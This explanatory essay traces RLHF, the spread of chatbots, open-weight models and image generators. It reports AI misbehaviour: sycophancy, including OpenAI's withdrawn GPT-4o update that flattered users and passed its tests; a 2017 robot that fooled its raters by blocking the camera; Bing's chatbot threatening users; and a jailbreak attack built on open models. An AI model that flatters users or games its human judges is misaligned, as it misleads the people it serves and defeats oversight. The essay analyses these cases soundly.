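Research attention is a poor guide to everyday use. Research had shifted towards neural networks by 2020, as Koch and Peterson's counts showed. But in a survey that year by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, about four in five data scientists said they used linear or logistic regression, which calculate a weighted sum, much as a risk score adds up points. About two in five used convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet.

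The survey's respondents were volunteers from a site popular with machine-learning enthusiasts, which probably inflated the figure for neural networks. The survey also predates the spread of chatbots, and it counts practitioners rather than the people affected by their work. Nobody has a reliable count of the methods that public agencies use, and the agencies often know little about how their own systems behave. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and Rotterdam said that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups more often.

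## Chatbots trained on human feedback

Unlike the people scored by welfare agencies, who had no say, chatbot users choose to use the technology, and more than a billion people now do so every week. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. Its core is a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Without further training, such a model may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns the model into an assistant by rewarding answers that people prefer. Safety researchers developed much of the method, hoping to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. RLHF helped make language models popular, but it can reward pleasing answers over correct ones.

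### Training on comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula for the reward, and nobody has a good one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. People can still recognise a good attempt, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this ability to train simulated robots and programs that play video games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could judge everything the robot did, so a second neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict people's choices and scored the rest.

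In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and called the result InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. For each of a set of requests, contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

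The reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which answer a person will choose:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Chess ratings work in much the same way. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 means a predicted 69% chance that a contractor prefers A. If the contractor chooses B, training moves both rewards in proportion to the error, which is 0.69. With a step size of 0.5, A's reward falls by 0.345 to 0.855 and B's rises by 0.345 to 0.745, which lowers the predicted chance of A to 53%. In a real reward model, training changes the network's weights, so the rewards of similar answers move too.

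When the language model trains against these rewards, a penalty keeps it close to the version that imitated the contractors:

score = reward − β × ln(new chance of giving the answer ÷ original chance)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points (0.1 × ln 10). Without the penalty, the language model could drift into strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

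The result depends heavily on the raters and their instructions. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly the contractors and researchers. Developers have since added rewards for answers that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right.

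### From safety project to product

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before that paper thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He expected the simple method to run into problems eventually, because people struggle to judge the consequences of what an AI system does. But few researchers were interested in those problems while the method itself seemed impractical. An OpenAI team started adapting it to language models in 2018 and finished a first version in 2019. Some of the team then began putting the results into production, which led to InstructGPT.

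InstructGPT gave companies a commercial reason to adopt the method. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 first received examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who produced it.

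OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same week. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released Claude in March. Within a year, training on human preferences was a standard step in making a chatbot.

### Why ChatGPT spread

ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and better training alone cannot explain why. OpenAI had offered InstructGPT models to software developers since January 2022. A few days before ChatGPT appeared, it gave them text-davinci-003, a new model trained on human feedback, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. ChatGPT differed mainly in that anyone could use it for free, in conversation, on an ordinary web page.

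Ease of use and free access were not enough either. In August 2022, Meta released a free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the American public. It was about as large as GPT-3, but it soon became known for repeating conspiracy theories and never caught on. The two cases suggest that a chatbot had to be good enough to keep people's interest, and that free access then let people discover that it was.

Most users still do not pay. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including businesses, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

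The effect of press attention is harder to isolate, because journalists wrote about ChatGPT partly because many people were trying it. Coverage probably encouraged imitation, which the Bass model represents with the coefficient q. It also put pressure on rivals. Nine days after the release, Fortune (2022) published an article on whether ChatGPT threatened Google, quoting a podcast host who thought taking even 5% of Google's market share would be "a huge number".

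Competition made chatbots more widely used but reduced ChatGPT's lead. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports that ChatGPT neared a billion weekly users in July 2026, seven months later than OpenAI had projected. Gemini then had 950 million monthly users and the advantage of being included in Google's search engine.

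Arthur's model helps explain why ChatGPT's early lead did not shut out its rivals. ChatGPT gained little from increasing returns, because a chatbot is about as useful whether or not a person's friends use it, and switching to another takes minutes. The training method, however, had no comparable rival, since ChatGPT's main competitors also used human feedback.

### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

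This preference may be weaker than it sounds. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three collections of human comparisons to see how often people chose the more agreeable answer:

| Collection and raters | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% |
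| Chatbot Arena, users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. People often favoured agreement when the user was right, which is not a problem. But when the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Changing who rates the answers, and how, might therefore remove much of the problem. The researchers worked at Meta, which trains chatbots, and used a language model to grade the answers. On a test set, the model agreed with the majority of human graders 92% of the time.

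A weak preference in the data can produce a strong one in the model. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If training balances reward and penalty optimally, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2 ÷ β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that flattered in half its answers would come to flatter in 88%. Real training may stop well short of that. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of amplification. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result: the direction in which a model drifts depends on whether, among the answers it already gives, those that endorse the user's view tend to earn higher rewards.

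Companies can make the problem worse after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Chatbot features that carry information about a user from one conversation to the next may have a similar effect.

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The updated model praised users excessively, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

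Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released it to everyone on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's rules for its models already forbade sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "clearly has different goals than they want for it".

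About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. As with Robodebt, a single decision exposed a huge number of people to a flaw, but OpenAI reversed its decision within days rather than years.

Users do not reliably reject a flattering chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

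In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions after one conversation and did not track what people later did. Even so, it weakens the hope that dissatisfied customers will force companies to fix sycophancy, because the people whose judgement suffered were more satisfied.

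### Dependence and people in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress or of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The percentages below are from that report, and the numbers of people are calculated from the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number of people |
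|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates are also sensitive to small detection errors, because false alarms can outnumber true cases when those cases are rare. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, the errors would amount to 0.05% of users, which is most of the figure for psychosis and mania. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people were ill before they used it, and it may have helped some of them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot.

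In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Also in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and listed long conversations among the things it was working to improve.

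OpenAI then began sending some conversations showing acute distress to models that reason before they answer, and announced stronger protections for teenagers (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). By October, clinicians working with the company found that its new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult test conversations. The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of their ratings, so even experts often differ about the right answer.

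New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for children, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed that a human take over when a user of a human-like chatbot talks about suicide.

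These rules apply to chatbots whatever technique developers use, so they are likely to outlast RLHF. But this also means that the New York and California laws largely do not restrict flattery, since a chatbot can display every required reminder and still tell users that they are right about everything.

### Whether the research helped safety

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano still defended his work on human feedback. He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on difficult problems in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) until they have put the basic solutions into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients. He also thought that companies would have developed the method anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had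 made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum used by many safety researchers, replied that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He also saw a contradiction in supporters now saying that others would have done the work anyway, when they had earlier told him that it made a difference because others might not do it. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop the method, and that developing it early let researchers start sooner on what came next.

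Christiano and Habryka agreed more about the amount of investment than about its effects. Christiano accepted that an increase of $10 billion was plausible if total investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make the increase 2% to 5%. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen, but neither had a way to test these figures.

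They also disagreed about how much human feedback had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The text-davinci-003 comparison supports his view that the free chat page was important, but Ouyang and colleagues' results are less favourable to his claim about imitation. About 73% of the time, raters preferred InstructGPT over a model of the same size trained only to imitate contractors' answers.

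RLHF may matter even more for preventing bad answers than for producing good ones. In February 2023, Bing's chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for others, and Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations. Habryka took the episode as evidence that a company could not sell a chatbot without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used it. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly.

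It is also uncertain whether companies would have developed the method on their own. Google's DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, two months before ChatGPT appeared. But one of the paper's senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback, so Sparrow is weak evidence of independent discovery. Companies did have plenty of customer ratings and an obvious reason to use them, so without the safety researchers, the method would more plausibly have arrived a year or two later than never. If so, the researchers mainly affected when commercial chatbots arrived.

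Some critics also argue that training on human feedback hides problems, because models learn to avoid only what looks bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without human feedback, and that using it gives them realistic examples of models that mislead their judges. The GPT-4o update supports both sides. It gave researchers a clear example of such a model, but only after users' approval had helped train the fault into the model and then helped the model pass its tests.

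### What earlier chatbots had shown

The 2020 study found that conversational systems received little attention in media documents about AI safety before 2018, but psychologists, doctors and chatbot designers had already encountered most of these problems. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that turned people's statements into questions. His secretary, who knew that it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaoice, launched in 2014, was designed to form long-term emotional bonds with users, and its developers measured success by the number of exchanges in a conversation. A company that optimises for long conversations has little reason to discourage users from becoming dependent on its chatbot.

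In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and the company shut it down within a day. The thumbs-up button had a milder effect on GPT-4o, but both Microsoft and OpenAI let users' reactions influence a system without predicting the result.

The closest warning about how chatbots might respond to people in crisis came from studies of voice assistants. In 2016 Adam Miner and colleagues tested how four phone assistants, including Apple's Siri, responded to statements about suicide, rape and depression. The answers were inconsistent, and only one assistant referred the user to a helpline in response to "I was raped". Two years later, Timothy Bickmore and colleagues asked volunteers to use voice assistants for medical questions. In 29% of completed tasks, the volunteers chose an action that could have harmed a patient.

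The basic weakness of training on human approval was visible from the start. OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 research described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that people watching the clips thought it had succeeded. A developer who knew this example could have predicted that a chatbot would learn to seem right whether or not it was, and could have tested for flattery before release.

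The tests for voice assistants would have worked for chatbots too, since anyone can put Miner's questions to ChatGPT, but the remedies were harder to reuse. Apple could write a fixed reply to a sentence about suicide, but a language model composes a new answer each time, and the signs of danger may be spread over hundreds of messages. In 2026 OpenAI still called it a difficult, long-term challenge to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time.

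## Image and language models released for anyone to download

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because ChatGPT runs on computers that the company controls. Other developers release a model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run and modify the model. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing these *open weights*.

Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code needed to reproduce a model. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

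### Why release changes adoption

Users of a closed model usually pay its developer for each request, while users of an open model can run it themselves and pay only for computing. Suppose a closed service costs one cent per request, and renting a machine that can run an open model costs $3,000 a month. A firm that makes 100,000 requests a month would pay $1,000 for the closed service and should choose it. At a million requests, the closed service would cost $10,000, so the open model would save the firm $7,000 a month if it did the job well enough.

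Running a model locally also gives the user more control. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and no supplier can change the model or cut off access. Losing access is a real risk for foreign customers. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

Anyone can also train an open model further on their own examples and publish the result. The modified version may suit people the original did not, so use of the model can spread without more work by its first developer.

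### How diffusion models replaced adversarial networks

Image generators show how quickly this can happen, and how a change of technique can leave safety work behind. The leading technique of the late 2010s was the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator estimates the chance that an image is real. If the discriminator gives a fake image a 10% chance of being real, training adjusts the generator to raise that figure and adjusts the discriminator to lower it.

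By 2019 GANs could produce portraits that looked like photographs of people who didn't exist. But the generator and discriminator were hard to keep balanced during training. If the discriminator became too good, the generator had little to learn from, and a generator could succeed by producing the same few kinds of convincing image.

A *diffusion model* has a steadier task. Developers add random noise to photographs and train a network to work out what noise they added. For a single pixel:

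noisy value = *a* × original value + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

If the original value is 0.8, *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.8 and the noise is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. A network that estimates the noise correctly can recover the original, because (0.08 + 0.40) ÷ 0.6 = 0.8. An estimate of −0.4 would give 0.67 instead, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a written description.

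In May 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported that diffusion models had overtaken GANs. On a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, their model scored 4.59, compared with 6.95 for a leading GAN. However, a GAN makes an image in one pass through the network, while a diffusion model may need dozens or hundreds. Robin Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation by applying the noise to a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion, which uses their method, works with 16,384 numbers for a 512-by-512-pixel colour image instead of the full 786,432, a 48-fold reduction.

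### Detectors for the wrong generators

Safety researchers had prepared for fake images by building detectors, many of them for GAN images. Cozzolino, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* that most existing detectors generalised poorly, and designed one that could recognise images from GANs it had not been trained on. Their paper appeared seven months after OpenAI's result and eight months before the release of Stable Diffusion.

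Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* that detectors trained on GAN images failed on images from newer kinds of generator, such as diffusion models. The detectors had learned to look for the traces that GANs leave, and they classed everything else as real. For example, a detector that correctly classified 1,000 photographs but caught only 50 of 1,000 diffusion images would have an accuracy of 52.5%, barely better than chance.

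The alternative detector used a large network that others had already trained on pictures and text. It compared each new image with stored examples of real and fake ones and gave it the label of the closest match. Nobody had trained the network to look for GAN traces, so the detector did not depend on them. On unfamiliar generators, including diffusion models, it was 25.9 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier detector. That gap roughly measures how much accuracy the field lost by tying its detectors to GANs, and it is a reason to plan some safety research that does not depend on one technique.

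*Leveraging Hierarchical Image-Text Misalignment for Universal Fake Image Detection* (2025) found that a detector designed for diffusion images also struggled with unfamiliar generators. The paper's method beat the one from Ojha and colleagues by only 1.71 points on average, so the general approach Ojha and colleagues took was still competitive.

GAN images could still be used to train detectors that work on other kinds of generator. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) describes a detector that averaged 97.3% accuracy on a test covering many kinds of generator, even though all the fake images it was trained on came from a single GAN. The earlier detectors had failed because of what they learned from the GAN images, and researchers could correct that without collecting new images.

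### Stable Diffusion and its modified versions

The start-up Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, after developing it with university researchers and the company Runway. At the time, people could use OpenAI's rival system, DALL-E 2, only through OpenAI and only after it had admitted them from a waiting list. Stable Diffusion was free and ran on a good gaming computer. Its licence prohibited various harmful uses, but Stability AI could not monitor what people did with the model on their own computers, and users could remove its safeguards.

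Enthusiasts were soon sharing versions for particular styles and characters. One popular method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but an addition made from two tables, one of 1,000 × 4 numbers and one of 4 × 1,000, has only 8,000. The resulting files are small enough to exchange easily, and Civitai, a website launched in November 2022, became a major place to do so. Each addition made the original model more useful to the next person, an example of increasing returns.

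### Sexual deepfakes

Many of these versions imitate real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 such models available for download, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them just under 15 million times since the site's launch. Many had descriptions suggesting they were intended for making sexual images, which the hosting sites' terms of service prohibited. These figures do not measure the number of victims. The study probably captured only a fraction of the problem, because one download can produce any number of images and people also exchange models privately.

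Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from the companies that process its card payments. That pressure got the models removed from the site, which the site's own rules had not done, but it could not remove copies that people had already saved.

Anyone following the subject could have predicted that people would use image models to make fake sexual images of others. In 2019 an app called DeepNude used a GAN to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and its makers withdrew it within days. The same year, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Yet much of the technical work went into detectors, which only help people tell that an image is fake. A fake sexual image can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake, so a perfect detector would have prevented little of this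 harm.

Closed systems can cause the same harm. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Grok's owner, xAI, then restricted the feature, which Stability AI could not have done to a model on other people's computers.

The European Union's ban on "nudification" systems applies from December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever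 is higher.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps also requires providers of general-purpose image generators to build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, though that is too soon to judge enforcement (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026). The threat of a fine will probably work best on companies with European customers and assets. The ban also covers use, but regulators will rarely know what someone generates on a home computer.

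### The rise of Chinese language models

Open language models began spreading about six months after Stable Diffusion. Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights online within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Europe led at first, thanks to the French company Mistral, and the United States then took the lead with Llama 3. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Total downloads of Chinese models grew from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion a year later, while those of American models grew from 177 million to 723 million.

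Several other measures also put Chinese models ahead, though by different margins:

| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all kinds of model on Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | 41% |
| Total downloads of leading open language models | To March 2026 | 56% |
| Open models chosen in research papers that used one model family | Published August 2026 | 60.5% |
| New modified versions of leading open language models | February 2026 | 70% |
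| Text processed by popular open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% |

The 41% comes from Hugging Face (2026), whose count includes models from individuals and groups with no clear country. The figure for research papers comes from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The other three figures come from Lambert and Brand, with the 56% calculated from their totals. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models, and its data cover only the ten most-used open models each month.

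Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most downloads of Chinese models. From January to mid-August 2026, people and programs downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face about 2.045 billion times, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

But download counts are a poor measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated test may download the same small model every night. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. They found that two large American models, from OpenAI and Nvidia, had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for models of similar size, while DeepSeek's V3.2 had fewer than expected. China's lead among large models is therefore less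 secure than the totals suggest, although Chinese models still lead in the OpenRouter data, which measure text rather than downloads.

### Price, licences and state policy

Price is the simplest explanation for the spread of Chinese models. In September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a standard index and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, reports that open models save users a lot of money once they can do a given task, but that many people still pay for the most capable closed model, which keeps making new tasks possible.

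Licences and the range of models on offer probably helped persuade developers to choose Chinese open models over American ones. Low prices don't explain the choice, because both are free to download. Qwen and DeepSeek licences let people modify and sell the models with few conditions. Meta requires products based on Llama 4 to display the words "Built with Llama", and Google's terms for its early Gemma models allowed it to restrict their use remotely. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these conditions. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences by August 2026, according to Hugging Face figures in TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). Moonshot, a Beijing company, is a partial exception, since businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

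Google later released Gemma 4 under the same licence as Qwen, so this advantage has shrunk. Chinese companies also released far larger models. In most months of 2026, the largest new American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion.

The role of the state is harder to separate from ordinary competition. China's government has endorsed open-source software in its economic plans since 2021. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which brings further adoption. American restrictions on chip exports may have unintentionally encouraged Chinese companies to release their models. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips will struggle to serve customers worldwide, but it can publish its weights and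 let customers run the model on their own chips.

DeepSeek's commercial success also persuaded other Chinese companies to release models. After its R1 model became famous in January 2025, Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* reports that leading Chinese companies came to see openness as a long-term competitive strategy.

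Other governments want models that no foreign company can switch off. In 2025, South Korea chose five national organisations to build competitive models. In February 2026, three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once.

Llama's share of new modified versions fell from as much as 44% in 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's rose to 69%. In 2024, Arthur's theory of increasing returns might have suggested that Llama was about to lock in its lead. But switching is easy because the same software runs most open models, and Hugging Face reports that interest in a new model lasts only about six weeks on average. Rai describes Qwen's ecosystem as potentially self-reinforcing, but Llama had the same advantage and lost its lead within about a year.

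### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trailed closed ones. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

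Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks may measure the gap more accurately.

The lag between closed models and downloadable ones gives safety researchers some warning. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability when it is released, they may have only three to ten months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. They would have longer if the developer reported what its unreleased models could do.

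### Moonshot's cuts and China's draft controls

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The earlier model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

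The cuts removed 9.5 points of the 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. The model probably kept most of its skill because finding flaws in software draws on the same knowledge as writing it, and Moonshot wanted the model to program well. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could also have used that model instead.

Removing material from the training data still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because people who download a model can remove its refusals but cannot make it reveal knowledge it never acquired. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that language models trained without text on biological threats were much harder to teach the subject later than models with other safeguards. The models could still use such information when someone supplied it in a request. The method may work better for specialised knowledge than for hacking,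 which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

On October 16, 2026, a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's concern that people could use AI to write malicious code and attack important information systems. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

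The proposal would leave most existing open models alone, because it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a programming interface. This distinction is reasonable because a copy of the weights is harder to control than a service, which the company can suspend. If China applied the rules strictly to future releases, its companies might publish fewer of their best models, and the download shares of 2026 would be a poor guide to later years.

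### Whether release makes AI safer

The main argument against release is that it is permanent. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user, suspend abusive accounts and look for signs of misuse. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but people may keep the old one. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Mozilla can shorten that delay, but nobody can remove the ability from every copy of GLM 5.3.

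Supporters of openness reply that outsiders can study a model properly only if they have its weights. With the weights, they can look inside the model, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may change or retire a closed model at any time. Researchers use open models heavily. In papers that used several model families, open models made up 59.3% of all uses, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*. Zou and colleagues used open models to develop their 2023 attack, then found that it also worked on closed chatbots, so their work warned companies of a weakness but also gave attackers a method.

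Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data cannot easily tell whether the model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds that when developers keep data and code private, their design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

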